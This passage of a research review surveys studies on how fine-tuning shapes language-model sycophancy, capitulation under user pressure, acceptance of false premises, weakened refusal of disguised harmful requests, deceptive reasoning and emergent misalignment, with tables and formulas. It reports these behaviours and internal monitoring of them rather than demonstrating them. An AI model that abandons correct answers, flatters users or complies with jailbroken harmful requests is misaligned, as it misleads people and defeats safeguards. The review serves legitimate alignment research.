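Neither study tested a specialist model, since warmth is not a professional field. Exam questions with worked answers are probably closer to the cold data, while transcripts of patient consultations or customer service are probably closer to the warm data. If tone affects a model's willingness to contradict users more than subject matter does, two medical datasets could have opposite effects on the same general model.

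### The layout of an answer

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Picky LLMs and Unreliable RMs*, changed the layout of specialist answers and tried to leave their meaning alone. They had a small Llama model rewrite the answers in medical, programming and science datasets as clearly itemised text, then fine-tuned three general models on either the original or the rewritten version, using LoRA. They measured refusal, by putting 5,000 harmful requests to each model and having another model judge the replies. The medical data gave these rates of unsafe replies:

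| Model | Before fine-tuning | After original medical data | After reformatted medical data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | 4.4% | 15.3% | 4.5% |
| Mistral | 16.0% | 41.2% | 37.7% |
| Qwen2 | 4.1% | 11.1% | 6.3% |

Reformatting the training data removed almost all of the loss for Llama-3. The benefit was smaller when the researchers disguised the requests with known tricks for getting past refusals. Llama-3's rate of unsafe replies then rose from 36.7% to 95.8% after training on the original medical data, and to 70.3% after training on the reformatted version. Reformatting usually helped with the programming and science data too, but it made Qwen2 trained on programming data slightly worse on plain harmful requests.

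The cause may be familiar wording rather than the layout. A Llama model did the rewriting, so the new answers were probably closer to what Llama-3 would have written anyway. Training on familiar text changes the model less, so it forgets less. The results fit this explanation, since Llama-3 recovered almost everything it had lost and Mistral only about a seventh.

A second experiment is harder to explain that way. Fine-tuning on one of the datasets, about Singapore's culture, did little harm to refusal, and Li and colleagues noticed that thousands of its answers contained phrases such as "as an AI". GPT-4 had written these phrases, often to warn that it had no current information. When the researchers removed them from the reformatted answers, the rate of unsafe replies rose from 3.1% to 39.3% for Llama-3, from 24.0% to 38.0% for Mistral and from 4.3% to 5.8% for Qwen2. The topic and layout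 stayed the same, but the answers no longer showed an assistant mentioning its own limits, which is close to abstention, and refusal weakened as a result.

The prompts in the medical data, by contrast, told the model to act as a medical professional. Deleting that instruction from the reformatted data lowered Llama-3's rate of unsafe replies to disguised requests from 70.3% to 45.7%, but made almost no difference for Mistral or Qwen2. The effect of a given feature of the data evidently depends on the model, which limits what anyone can predict from the data alone.

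### False premises in routine work

The way a request is written can suppress correction even without training. In *Knowing but Not Correcting*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) wrote 300 requests that each contained a false premise, such as a question about the features of Tesla's Model S at its launch in 2008, although the car went on sale in 2012. They gave eight models each request on its own, then again with details typical of ordinary work, including a reason for asking, a format for the answer, and an instruction to add nothing else. Leaving the premise uncorrected is a form of deference to a claim, although the pressure comes from the task and not from the user's opinion.

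The models corrected between 80% and 99% of the false premises when they saw them without the framing. With the framing, GPT-5.1 accepted 89.6% of the premises it had corrected before, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted 31.0% and Qwen3.5-Plus accepted 19.3%. These rates are high partly because the researchers tried up to ten versions of the framing for each premise and counted a failure if the model fully accepted the premise in any of them. In a separate test of the framing's components, GPT-5.1 fully accepted 30.0% of the premises when all the components were present, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 fully accepted 4.0%.

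That test also measured the effects of different parts of the framing. On average across six models, adding a reason for asking raised full acceptance by only 0.4 percentage points. A format requirement raised it by 3.3 points, a length limit by 8.9 and a mild instruction to stick to the request by 10.1. With everything combined, it rose by 32.6 points.

Firmer instructions had far larger effects. With a 50-word limit and no instruction about scope, GPT-5.1 accepted 10.3% of the premises. The rate rose to 61.0% when the user added that there was no need to verify the basics, and to 90.0% when the user asked for a statement of fact without caveats. It fell to 38.0% when the user also told the model to ignore its safety guidelines, perhaps because that wording triggered its refusal training. Lack of space was not the cause, since with a limit of 3,000 words instead of 50, GPT-5.1 still accepted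 11.7% of premises (down from 18.3%) and Gemini 3 Flash accepted 39.5% (up from 29.3%).

One can object that a user who asks for no caveats got what they asked for. This is a reasonable objection for the strongest wordings, but a user who doesn't know that a date is wrong hasn't asked for a wrong date. Qwen3.5-9B assigned the false words about the same probability with the framing as without it, so Chen and colleagues conclude that the model still detects the error but doesn't act on it.

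Specialist training data consists largely of such requests, with prompts that describe a task and a format and answers that contain only the result. If a single instruction to add nothing can stop a model from correcting a user, training on thousands of examples that add nothing might stop it permanently. This is plausible, but Chen and colleagues did not fine-tune any model on their requests, so their study does not test it. Their result does mean that researchers running a before-and-after study could mistake the effect of the prompt for an effect of training if they test the specialist model with its usual work prompt and the general model with a bare question.

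### Agreement learned from neutral-looking pairs

In the cases so far, a reader of the training data could see the feature in question, such as a warm phrase or a missing disclaimer. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports a case where the feature was not visible. The study measured how often OLMo-3-7B, an open model with public training data, gave up a correct answer when challenged. It used 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study first answered correctly, and followed each answer with one of 11 objections, ranging from "Are you sure?" to a demand that the model acknowledge its mistake. The model gave up 12% of its correct answers after SFT and 32% after DPO.

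As a shortcut, OLMo's developers used a large model, Qwen3-32B, to write every preferred answer in about half of the DPO pairs, and a tiny one, Qwen3-0.6B, to write every rejected answer. The large model is better at most things, but it is also 22.5 times as likely as the small one to capitulate on this test.

DPO trains a model as if each answer had a hidden score, and with pairs made in this way, the score that best explains the preferences is

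$$r(y) = \ln\frac{p_C(y)}{p_R(y)}$$

where $p_C$ and $p_R$ are the probabilities that the preferred and the rejected writer would produce answer $y$. An answer scores well if it is typical of the large model and untypical of the small one. The trained model therefore moves towards whatever distinguishes the two writers, which includes their behaviour in situations that the pairs never show. Blank and colleagues tested this by training 15 models on pairs from different writers. The logarithm of the ratio between the two writers' capitulation rates accounted for 76% of the variation in how often the trained models capitulated.

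OLMo capitulated 35% of the time when it was trained with the large model's answers preferred. Reversing the labels so that the small model's answers were preferred, with the same prompts and answers, reduced this to 0.6%.

The researchers searched the data for a more obvious cause and didn't find one. Only 4% of the pairs were conversations with more than one user turn, and the user corrected a fact in just 11 of them. Preferred answers agreed with the user no more often than rejected ones. When only one answer in a pair accepted a user's false premise, that answer was preferred just 10.6% of the time, so the data appeared to favour correction. Removing the 60,000 examples that seemed most responsible had little effect.

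This supports the idea that training data can teach agreement, but also makes it harder to test, because someone could read every example and find nothing wrong. The effect may matter less for specialist models, many of which receive only SFT. When Blank and colleagues used SFT on the preferred answers alone, capitulation rose less than half as much as with DPO. Using answers from a mix of models also helped. Tülu-3-8B, whose developers did this, capitulated slightly less after DPO than before, but more than twice as often when the researchers replaced its answer pairs with ones from the large and small Qwen models.

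The test's prompt instructed the models to give only a concise, decisive answer without explanation, the kind of instruction that suppressed corrections in Chen and colleagues' study.

### Wrong answers in specialist data

Specialist data also contains errors, and their effects can spread beyond the field. When training on narrow bad data leads to broad misbehaviour, researchers call it emergent misalignment. In the best-known case, which Betley and colleagues described in 2025, models trained to write insecure code without warning the user also gave unsafe advice and behaved deceptively in conversations unrelated to code.

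In *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, Ouyang, T and Jin (2025) tested how many errors this takes. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples from law, health, finance or programming, with 10% to 90% of the answers wrong. Another model then judged the quality and safety of the answers to 100 new questions in the same field, so the study measured neither sycophancy nor refusal. When 90% of the legal examples contained obvious errors, the judge rated 87 of the 100 answers dangerous. The number fell to 37 with errors in 75% of the examples, 6 at 50%, 1 at 25% and 0 at 10%. It fell in much the same way for health and finance.

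Ouyang and colleagues warn in their abstract of a dramatic decline with 10% to 25% wrong data, but dangerous answers were almost absent at those levels. The share of excellent answers did decline. GPT-4o without fine-tuning gave 78 excellent legal answers out of 100, and the version fine-tuned on 90% correct data gave 9. The errors may not have caused this drop, because the study has no model fine-tuned on entirely correct data, and the point plotted at 100% correct is GPT-4o without fine-tuning. Shorter or plainer training answers could have produced the same decline.

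Many of the reprinted wrong answers are also reassuring. Examples include the claims that a drooping eyelid is just tiredness, that a first drink-driving offence is hardly taken seriously, and that municipal bonds carry no risk. A model trained on such answers may be learning to tell people what they want to hear, as well as learning wrong facts.

In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025), Hu, Wang and colleagues come closer to measuring sycophancy. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on correct, subtly wrong or severely wrong answers in medicine, mathematics and programming, then tested it on DeceptionBench, one part of which covers sycophancy. The benchmark counts a reply as deceptive when the model's written reasoning matches the answer it gives without pressure but its final answer contradicts that reasoning.

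| Training data | Sycophancy | All deception |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0% | 26.9% |
| Correct medical answers | 14.0% | 22.2% |
| Subtly wrong medical answers | 25.6% | 29.4% |
| Severely wrong medical answers | 25.6% | 34.5% |
| Ordinary instructions (Alpaca) | 27.9% | 25.7% |

The medical results fit the view that the content of the training examples matters more than their field. Training on correct medical answers left sycophancy unchanged, while training on wrong ones nearly doubled it. The pattern was similar for mathematics and programming. On a separate test of honesty under pressure, the model scored 55.1 when asked for facts after training on correct medical data, and 38.0 after training on wrong medical data.

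Hu and colleagues trained the Llama model in the last row as a control, on everyday instructions with no deliberate errors, and its sycophancy rose as much as with bad medical advice. When they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same data, its sycophancy fell from 69.8% to 7.0%. The rise in Llama could mean that ordinary instruction data teaches compliance by its form alone, but such data should then not have made Qwen less sycophantic. One possible reason for the difference is that Qwen started out extremely sycophantic and Llama did not, so the same examples moved both towards some middle level.

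The sycophancy part of the test is also small. Its percentages suggest a set of about 43 questions, so the comparison between correct and wrong medical data would be 6 replies against 11, a difference that could be due to chance. The fall in Qwen, from about 30 replies to 3, is too large to dismiss as chance.

Data chosen for user satisfaction may carry the same risk even if it contains no deliberate errors. Hu and colleagues simulated conversations between Llama and users seeking therapy, had the simulated users rate the conversations, and fine-tuned the model on the best-rated ones. Sycophancy rose from 14.0% to 23.3% even when all the users had harmless intentions. It reached 37.2% when half the users wanted support for something harmful, such as a return to heavy drinking. A company that trains a medical or legal assistant on its highest-rated conversations would be doing something similar.

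### What should happen if the examples are the cause

If the training examples teach agreement, the loss of willingness to contradict users should depend on the style and content of the data, not on how narrow the field is. Two medical models made from the same general model could then differ more from each other than a medical model differs from a legal one. A narrow dataset should do little harm if its example responses sometimes correct people, but a broad dataset without such corrections could do a good deal. Fine-tuning on Alpaca, which covers a wide range of everyday topics, weakened refusal in two models, which suggests that narrowness isn't required.

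Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, provide the best evidence that the field itself matters little. They fine-tuned five models on deliberately sycophantic answers to legal or medical questions, then asked neutral questions in other fields, including finance, security and sport. A judge model counted how many replies were sycophantic. Across models and training settings, the rates in two fields followed a line of the form

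$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{other}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{trained}})$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is a standard transformation that stretches out rates near 0% and 100%. For sycophancy, $\alpha$ was close to zero and $\beta$ close to one, which means that the rates were about equal. A model that had become sycophantic about law was about as sycophantic about money. Unsafe advice carried over less completely, and restricting training to the model's last few layers limited its spread, but the same restriction did nothing to contain sycophancy. The training data was sycophantic by design, so this shows how far the lesson travels once a model has learned it. It doesn't show that ordinary legal or medical data teaches it.

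If forgetting is the cause, two models that learn the same facts and end up equally far from the general model should lose about the same amount of earlier behaviour. If the training examples are the cause, the model that learned from warm or uncritical answers should defer to users more. None of the studies above measured both how far a model moved from the general model and how much it deferred to users, and reformatting or rewriting the answers also changes how far the model moves.

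If the training examples teach agreement, a model fine-tuned on data that includes refusals but no corrections should refuse as reliably as before but resist false claims less, as happened with the warm models. Fine-tuning on many harsh, accurate corrections could even make a model more resistant to false claims than the original.

This account can explain almost any result after the fact, since every dataset has some feature that might have taught the behaviour. Blank and colleagues extend these features to include ones that no reader can see. In a fair test, researchers would name the feature in advance and change it while keeping the questions and facts the same. Finding only that a medical model is more agreeable than the model it was fine-tuned from does not show whether the cause was the medical content, the manner of the answers or the training itself.

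## The view that there is little to lose, or something to gain

On a third view, specialist training can do little harm because general chat models already give way so often. They have little firmness to forget, and they already have the habit of agreement that training examples might teach. People who take this view can add that a model is harder to talk out of a right answer when it knows its field well, so the training may even help.

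*Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (2026) covers 19 general models, many of which moved towards the user's answer even when evidence in the prompt contradicted it. The accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B fell from 50.5% to 7.4% when the user appealed to an authority. A test with pressure this strong could miss harm from specialist fine-tuning, because a model that already gives way nearly every time can't get much worse. But the effect varied with the kind of pressure, so the same model may have more room to get worse under a milder objection.

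### Deference in base models, capitulation in chat models

Yao and colleagues tested 13 published versions of open models from five families, ranging from base models to released chat models. They asked the models multiple-choice questions with and without a sentence that named one of the options, and measured how much the sentence reduced each model's margin for its own answer.

Every base model deferred to claims in the question, and to some sources more than others. A professor's statement affected them more than one from a stranger who is nearly always wrong, and a user who insisted affected them more than the professor. Chat training mostly preserved this order. In 196 of 200 comparisons between two such sentences, the same one had the stronger effect on the base model and on the chat model made from it. A sentence that only mentioned an option, without endorsing it, had between half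 and all of the effect of the professor's statement, so part of the effect isn't deference in the ordinary sense.

The results were different for capitulation, which was tested by having the user reply to the model's answer with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." The base models dropped at most 20% of their right answers, except that Qwen2.5 dropped more of those it held least firmly. Most of the released chat models dropped over half of their loosely held answers, and they still dropped between 6% and 52% of their firmest ones. The test covered only three base models because the OLMo-2 base model stopped answering with a letter.

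Base models do change their answers under some kinds of objection. When the user replied "I think the answer is B", the base version of Llama-3.1 switched to the user's option about half the time, no matter how strongly it had favored its original answer. The chat models switched between 61% and 100% of the time.

Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, go further and attribute most of the susceptibility to chat training, even when the pressure is only a casual hint in the prompt. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) suggests how both views could be partly right. It traces agreement to particular attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. The base model already had this mechanism, but among the heads that carry a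 stated opinion, the ten strongest had more than twice the effect in the chat model.

### Disagreement over the training stage

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, found that base models abandoned right answers more often than their fine-tuned versions. They tested SmolLM3 3B, OLMo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B after each training stage, using objections that always named a wrong answer and sometimes cited an invented paper. The base models switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 59% to 78% of exchanges. Supervised fine-tuning reduced this to between 51% and 61%. Preference training then lowered the rate further in two models and raised it by 3.3 percentage points in OLMo 3.

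Half of these objections came before the model's answer, so the rate combines capitulation with deference. For the other half, the base models' prompt ended with "Revised Answer:", which strongly suggests that the answer should change. The chat models had no such cue, so the test probably overstates how readily base models capitulate.

Yang and colleagues also measured agreement with users' opinions, and how often the models validated people seeking advice or avoided giving them direct guidance. On both measures, all three models scored higher after SFT than as base models, and preference training added at most 7.2 points. The largest increase after SFT, 11.7 points on opinions, came during OLMo 3's reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, although that method rewards only answers that pass a check.

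Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, followed 741 versions of models from 30 training histories, most of them saved during pretraining. They wrote the model's first answer themselves, a verdict that some act was morally wrong or acceptable, and then had the user state the opposite opinion. To measure capitulation, they subtracted the rate at which the verdict changed after a neutral remark. (The model might never have given the first verdict itself, so a change isn't necessarily an error.)

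In most of the histories, deference and capitulation were present before chat training began. In OLMo-3 7B, capitulation to a stated opinion rose from 24 to 59 percentage points within 2,000 training steps, as the developers introduced instruction-style data late in pretraining. In Apertus v1 8B, it stayed low until SFT raised it from 10 to 27 points. Between the base model and the released one, capitulation typically changed by 11 points, up in some cases and down in others.

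The three studies therefore disagree about when in training capitulation begins. Yao and colleagues find that it begins in chat training, from SFT onwards, while Huang and Cai usually find it earlier. Yang and colleagues also find high rates in base models on factual questions, but they consider SFT a major source of agreement with opinions and of flattering advice. None of the three studies identifies preference training as the main cause, but Blank and colleagues' experiments with OLMo-3-7B point to DPO.

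Differences between the tests could explain much of this. A model may drop a verdict written for it more readily than one it chose itself, and suggesting a specific alternative puts more pressure on it than just objecting. Even small changes in wording matter. *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026) tried 12 new wordings of the same kind of pressure on three small models, and the average rate of giving way was 13 to 29 percentage points lower than with the original wording.

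The claim that general models were never firm is too sweeping. When Huang and Cai used factual claims instead of moral verdicts, an opposing opinion added 50 points to the rate at which OLMo-3 7B Instruct changed its verdict, but only 9 points to the rate for Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 chat model. A specialist model made from the Llama model would have much more firmness to lose than one made from OLMo.

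A model can also become more likely to give way on some questions while its average stays the same. Huang and Cai found that chat training largely determines which questions a model gives way on. They used other models to predict the 20% of questions on which Tülu-3 70B was most sensitive to pressure. They correctly identified 90% of these questions using the version saved after DPO and 50% using a different chat model made from the same base, compared with 20% expected by chance. Specialist fine-tuning is a further training stage, so it may change which questions a model gives way on without changing how often it does so overall.

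### If fine-tuning pulls a model back towards its base

The drift that Hunter and colleagues measured suggests that specialist training might move a chat model part of the way back towards its base. If so, the model could give in less often when a user merely objects, but defer more often when the user makes a claim. In Yao and colleagues' tests, base models seldom dropped an answer just because the user doubted it. But their margins were about two to twenty times smaller, and a wrong suggestion in the question overturned more of their answers. The prediction is an inference from general models at different stages of training, and none of these studies tested it in a specialist model.

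It could be wrong in several ways. In three of the five families, a given claim moved the base model less than the chat model, which partly offsets the smaller margins. Specialist training may also widen margins within its own field, so deference rises only on other subjects. And if base models capitulate as readily as Huang and Cai report, a drift towards them may not reduce capitulation at all.

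Researchers could test the inference by taking a released chat model whose base version is also public and fine-tuning it on specialist data in which no user is mistaken. At several points during training, they would measure deference and capitulation separately, along with the margins and the model's KL divergence from both the base and the original chat model. If the inference is correct, deference should rise and capitulation should fall as the model moves closer to its base.

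OLMo-3 7B allows a sharper test because its developers made two chat models from the same base. In Huang and Cai's moral test, the Instruct version gives in less than the base, and the Think version gives in more. If fine-tuning makes models drift back towards the base, training both versions on the same medical data should make Instruct give in more and Think give in less. If training on the data instead makes models more inclined to agree, both should give in more.

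### A wider margin or a weaker push

De Marez and colleagues provide the best evidence for the claim that knowledge protects a model. They tested 56 open models with 0.3 to 32 billion parameters (trainable numbers). Each question offered the true answer and a plausible false one, and they kept only questions on which the model preferred the true answer without pressure. They then added one of 13 kinds of social pressure or context.

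Eight of these endorsed the false answer, citing a user's belief at four levels of certainty, a majority opinion, a random person's word or an expert's word, or offering a bribe. They changed between 17% of answers, when the user was very unsure, and 55%, when an expert backed the false answer. The other five gave social context without endorsing an answer, for instance by describing the user as a professor, and changed fewer than 1% of answers. A user's credentials thus had almost no effect unless the prompt also pointed to a wrong answer.

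To compare two models, the researchers split the difference between their margins under pressure into a difference in initial commitment to the truth ($S_0$) and a difference in susceptibility to pressure ($\Delta S$):

$$S^{(2)} - S^{(1)} = \bigl(S_0^{(2)} - S_0^{(1)}\bigr) + \bigl(\Delta S^{(2)} - \Delta S^{(1)}\bigr)$$

Suppose a general model starts with a margin of 2 and a false claim lowers it by 3. The margin ends at −1, so the model gives the false answer. If a specialist model starts with a margin of 5 and the claim lowers it by 4, it ends at 1 and the model keeps the right answer, even though the claim lowered its margin more.

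Chat training did roughly this in the 23 pairs of base and chat models. It raised the starting margin in favour of the true answer by a median of 10.75, and it reduced the share of changed answers on the same questions from 23.3% to 16.3%. Pressure also moved the chat models further in absolute terms, but after allowing for the wider spread of their margins, the researchers found no reliable difference in how susceptible the models were to pressure from the user. The chat models gave way less because they favoured the truth more strongly to begin with.

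Small models did not reliably benefit from chat training. The chat version was firmer than its base in 17 of the 23 pairs, and five of the six exceptions had 4 billion parameters or fewer. Below 7 billion parameters, chat training raised the rate of changed answers under the most damaging kind of pressure by a median of 42 percentage points in the pairs where it hurt, and lowered it by 9 points in the pairs where it helped. In the smallest models, the margin grew only modestly and susceptibility increased.

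If specialist training works the same way, a large model should become harder to sway on facts it had only partly learned, while a small one might learn the same facts and still become easier to sway. Both predictions are extrapolations, since De Marez and colleagues did not test specialist models. Yao and colleagues point out that a wide margin protects wrong answers from correction as well as right answers from bad suggestions.

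### Where knowledge protects less

A wide margin helps most when the user's claim is part of the question. In Yao and colleagues' conversations, the user named another option after the model had answered. OLMo-2's chat versions then changed all of their most firmly held answers. The chat versions of Mistral and Llama-3.1 changed nearly all of theirs, but Qwen2.5's changed only about a quarter. For many models, then, learning more medicine could reduce deference but barely affect this kind of capitulation.

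Yang and colleagues' results also differ sharply by subject. The table shows how often an objection turned a right answer into a wrong one:

| Model | Maths, base | Maths, released | Medicine, base | Medicine, released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 65.6% | 25.2% | 66.1% | 80.2% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 76.8% | 60.6% | 84.1% | 81.6% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 54.6% | 24.6% | 61.2% | 71.9% |

All three models became firmer on maths, but two of them gave way more often on medicine than their base models had. Extra practice may be part of the reason, since the fine-tuning data for OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 included collections of maths word problems. A model can also recalculate a sum when a user objects, but it can't derive the symptoms of a disease. The maths questions have a single numerical answer, while the medical answers were free text that another model had to judge. The base and released models were also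 challenged on different sets of correct answers.

Other comparisons suggest that knowledge plays a smaller role. *Not Just RLHF* (2026) measured how often a model gave way on questions where it had assigned the right answer a probability above 70%. The rate was 44.0% in the humanities and 78.1% in college computer science, although the computer science set had only 32 questions. In *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (2026), a Qwen model abandoned right answers mostly in English, the language in which it was most competent.

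*PARROT* (2025) fits the protective view better. The models it covers were especially likely to follow false claims about obscure facts, which the paper attributes to weak knowledge. But the results varied much more between models than between subjects. GPT-4 followed the false claim on 98.0% of obscure-fact questions and 85.9% of abstract algebra questions, while GPT-5 did not exceed 9.0% in any subject. GPT-5 is also more capable, so some of the gap may come from better knowledge.

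*Conduct Under Pressure* (2026) compared sixty models and found that more capable models more often held their position and backed it with evidence (correlation 0.57), and less often gave way while adding a warning (correlation −0.55). The company that made the model accounted for 58% of the variation in how often models gave way with a warning. A developer who wants a firm specialist model may therefore gain more from starting with a firm general model than from teaching it more about the field.

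## The same model tested before and after fine-tuning

A specialist model and an unrelated general model usually differ in pretraining data, chat training and size. Testing one model before and after fine-tuning removes those differences. If both versions answer the same questions under the same prompt and settings, only fine-tuning or chance can explain a gap between them.

Using the same questions also makes small changes easier to detect. Suppose that after fine-tuning the model newly gives way on a share $b$ of the $n$ questions and newly holds firm on a share $c$. The change in its rate of giving way, and the standard error of that change, are

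$$\Delta = b - c, \qquad \text{SE} \approx \sqrt{\frac{b + c - (b-c)^2}{n}}$$

With 500 questions, $b$ = 6% and $c$ = 4%, the rate of giving way rises by 2 percentage points with a standard error of 1.4 points, so the rise could easily be due to chance. If the two versions had answered separate sets of 500 questions, and each had given way on about a fifth of them, the standard error would be about 2.5 points.

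Chance also affects the training itself. A seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the order of the examples, and a different seed produces a slightly different model. Measuring that variation requires repeated training runs, not more test questions. As another check, Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, recommends comparing two sets of answers from one unchanged model. The true difference is zero, so any gap is noise. A rise in misaligned answers from 0.4% to 0.9% after fine-tuning means little if two sets of answers from an unchanged model can differ by as much.

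Even when a model's behavior reliably differs after fine-tuning, finding out what in the training caused the difference requires a control, such as the "cold" models in the study of warmth training.

### Supervised fine-tuning against reinforcement learning

Maths and programming suit this design because software can check the answers, so researchers can apply both SFT and RLVR to the same problems. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (Elcock, Shen and colleagues, 2026) applied both methods to four chat models: Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen2.5-3B, Llama3.2-3B and Llama3.1-8B. The training sets contained roughly 7,500 maths problems and 2,700 programming problems. SFT trained each model to reproduce reference solutions, adjusting all of its weights.

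In RLVR, the model wrote 16 solutions to each problem and received a reward $R_i$ for each. The reward was 1 or 0 in maths, and the share of software tests passed in programming. The training then strengthened or weakened each solution according to

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the 16 rewards. If four of 16 maths solutions are right, each right one gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 are right, there is nothing to prefer and the rewards teach the model nothing. RLVR thus shifts the balance among answers that the model already writes, whereas SFT can push it towards text it would rarely have produced.

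Elcock and colleagues measured 15 behaviours in six categories:

- safety, meaning refusal of harmful requests, whether plain or disguised
- factuality, meaning truthfulness and hallucination
- stance stability, which covers sycophancy and whether the model keeps its view when someone rewords the question
- social harm, meaning toxic language and bias
- controllability, which covers six tendencies such as accepting correction and seeking power
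- instructability, meaning obedience to instructions about format and content

There are 60 scores, one for each behaviour in each model, and each is averaged over maths and programming. The researchers treated a score as unchanged only if the data ruled out a shift of five points or more.

| | SFT | RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| Average size of change | 4.96 points | 1.53 points |
| Clearly changed | 18 of 60 | 3 of 60 |
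| Unchanged | 32 of 60 | 47 of 60 |
| Unclear | 10 of 60 | 10 of 60 |

Harmful and beneficial changes were about equally common after SFT, and individual scores moved by as much as 26 points. The two methods differed most in safety, factuality and controllability.

The researchers tested sycophancy, which is in none of those three categories, with 3,975 two-option questions, counting how often the model favoured the option that matched the user's stated opinion. This is closest to deference, although agreeing with an opinion isn't always an error. No user objected to an answer, so the study didn't measure capitulation. Sycophancy was not among the three scores that clearly changed under RLVR. For SFT, the researchers chart the results and say in the text only that sycophancy worsened early in training and later partly recovered.

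The two factuality benchmarks, TruthfulQA and HalluLens, are the closest measures of honesty, which has no separate score. HalluLens includes 250 questions about things that don't exist, which the model should decline to answer. SFT changed factuality much more than RLVR did, except in Llama3.1-8B. After RLVR, that model answered more HalluLens questions instead of declining them, and its hallucination rate rose sharply. The researchers note that its scores were unusual to begin with.

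**Calibration** was not part of the study.

Some of the gap between SFT and RLVR may come from the training settings. The learning rate for SFT was four times that for RLVR in maths and twice that in programming, and RLVR also included a light KL penalty. Each combination of model, method and dataset was trained only once, so the error margins reflect the choice of test questions but not random variation between training runs. That variation should affect the average over 60 scores fairly little, but it could distort the sycophancy result for any one model.

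### A penalty for moving away

If SFT causes damage by changing the model too much, limiting the change should reduce the damage. Elcock and colleagues tested this by retraining Qwen2.5-3B and Llama3.2-3B with a KL penalty on distance from the original model. They used three penalty strengths and counted 112 more detailed scores.

| Strength of penalty | Clearly changed | Unchanged | Average size of change |
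|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32 | 33 | 4.68 points |
| 0.05 | 33 | 30 | 4.26 points |
| 0.10 | 27 | 35 | 3.80 points |
| 0.50 | 13 | 46 | 2.29 points |

The strongest penalty halved the average change, though RLVR still preserved more. This is good evidence for the forgetting account. The penalty was applied on maths and programming prompts, yet it preserved behaviour on prompts about very different subjects. Similarly, in Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments, distance on one task predicted forgetting on another. The penalty also undid some of the improvements, because it pulls all behaviour back towards the original, so it might not suit a developer who starts with a very sycophantic model.

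The forgetting account explains the course of sycophancy during SFT less well. The models' internal states moved steadily further from the original throughout training, while some behaviours were recovering. If distance alone determined how much behaviour a model lost, sycophancy should have kept getting worse. Elcock and colleagues suggest that early training steps disturb many behaviours at once and that later steps are more specific to the task. They doubt that stopping early would help much, since the model has already drifted a good deal by the time it has learned the task. Stopping early might even leave the model close to its most sycophantic.

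### Internal directions

The same study looked for traces of these changes inside the models. For seven behaviours, sycophancy among them, the researchers collected contrasting examples, such as sycophantic and non-sycophantic replies to the same prompt, and averaged the model's internal states for each kind. The line between the two averages, $\mu_{\text{pos}}$ and $\mu_{\text{neg}}$, is the direction for that behaviour. They then compared its length before and after training:

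$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\lVert \mu_{\text{pos}} - \mu_{\text{neg}} \rVert_{\text{after}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{pos}} - \mu_{\text{neg}} \rVert_{\text{before}}}$$

A ratio below 1 means the fine-tuned model distinguishes the two kinds of example less sharply. SFT lowered the ratio for several behaviours, notably refusal, but left it fairly stable for stereotyping and coordination with other AI systems. RLVR mostly kept it near 1. In Qwen2.5-3B trained on maths, the refusal ratio was 0.87 with the weakest KL penalty and 0.92 with stronger ones.

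Across the trained models, changes in these distances correlated with changes in behaviour, at 0.81 for refusal, −0.95 for power-seeking and −0.78 for sycophancy (95% confidence interval −0.91 to −0.49). Elcock and colleagues suggest that a negative sign may mean that the direction represents the absence of the behaviour, or that the two scales run opposite ways. Someone who measured only the internal direction could therefore tell that sycophancy had probably changed, but would need a behavioural test to tell whether it had increased or decreased. The confidence interval is probably too narrow, because some of the points are successive versions from a single training run and so are not independent.

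### A long run on harmless instructions

In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) used LoRA to fine-tune four models (Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B) on 5,000 harmless examples from Alpaca, in a long run of 626 training steps. The current version of the paper doesn't give sycophancy scores from before and after that run. Kaplan credits Nghiem and colleagues with finding that long fine-tuning on harmless instruction data weakened resistance to sycophancy. That statement may rest on an earlier version of the paper, but it shouldn't count as a finding until someone publishes the scores.

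The study measured emergent misalignment by having the models answer 72 open-ended questions. GPT-4o rated each answer's alignment from 0 to 100, and answers below 30 counted as misaligned. In the Alpaca run, all four models stayed below the researchers' 6% danger line throughout.

The researchers tracked seven internal directions, including sycophancy, honesty and harmlessness. They found each direction by instructing the original model either to show the trait or to avoid it, then measured how far the fine-tuned model had moved along it on 115 everyday prompts. Alpaca moved the models so far that an alarm based only on the size of the main shift would have wrongly flagged about 69% of the saved versions. But sycophancy was among the three least useful directions for detecting misalignment in every model, so a low misalignment rate is weak evidence of whether a model has become more agreeable.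 The evidence on sycophancy after Alpaca training is still the small test by Hu and colleagues, which gave opposite results for two models.

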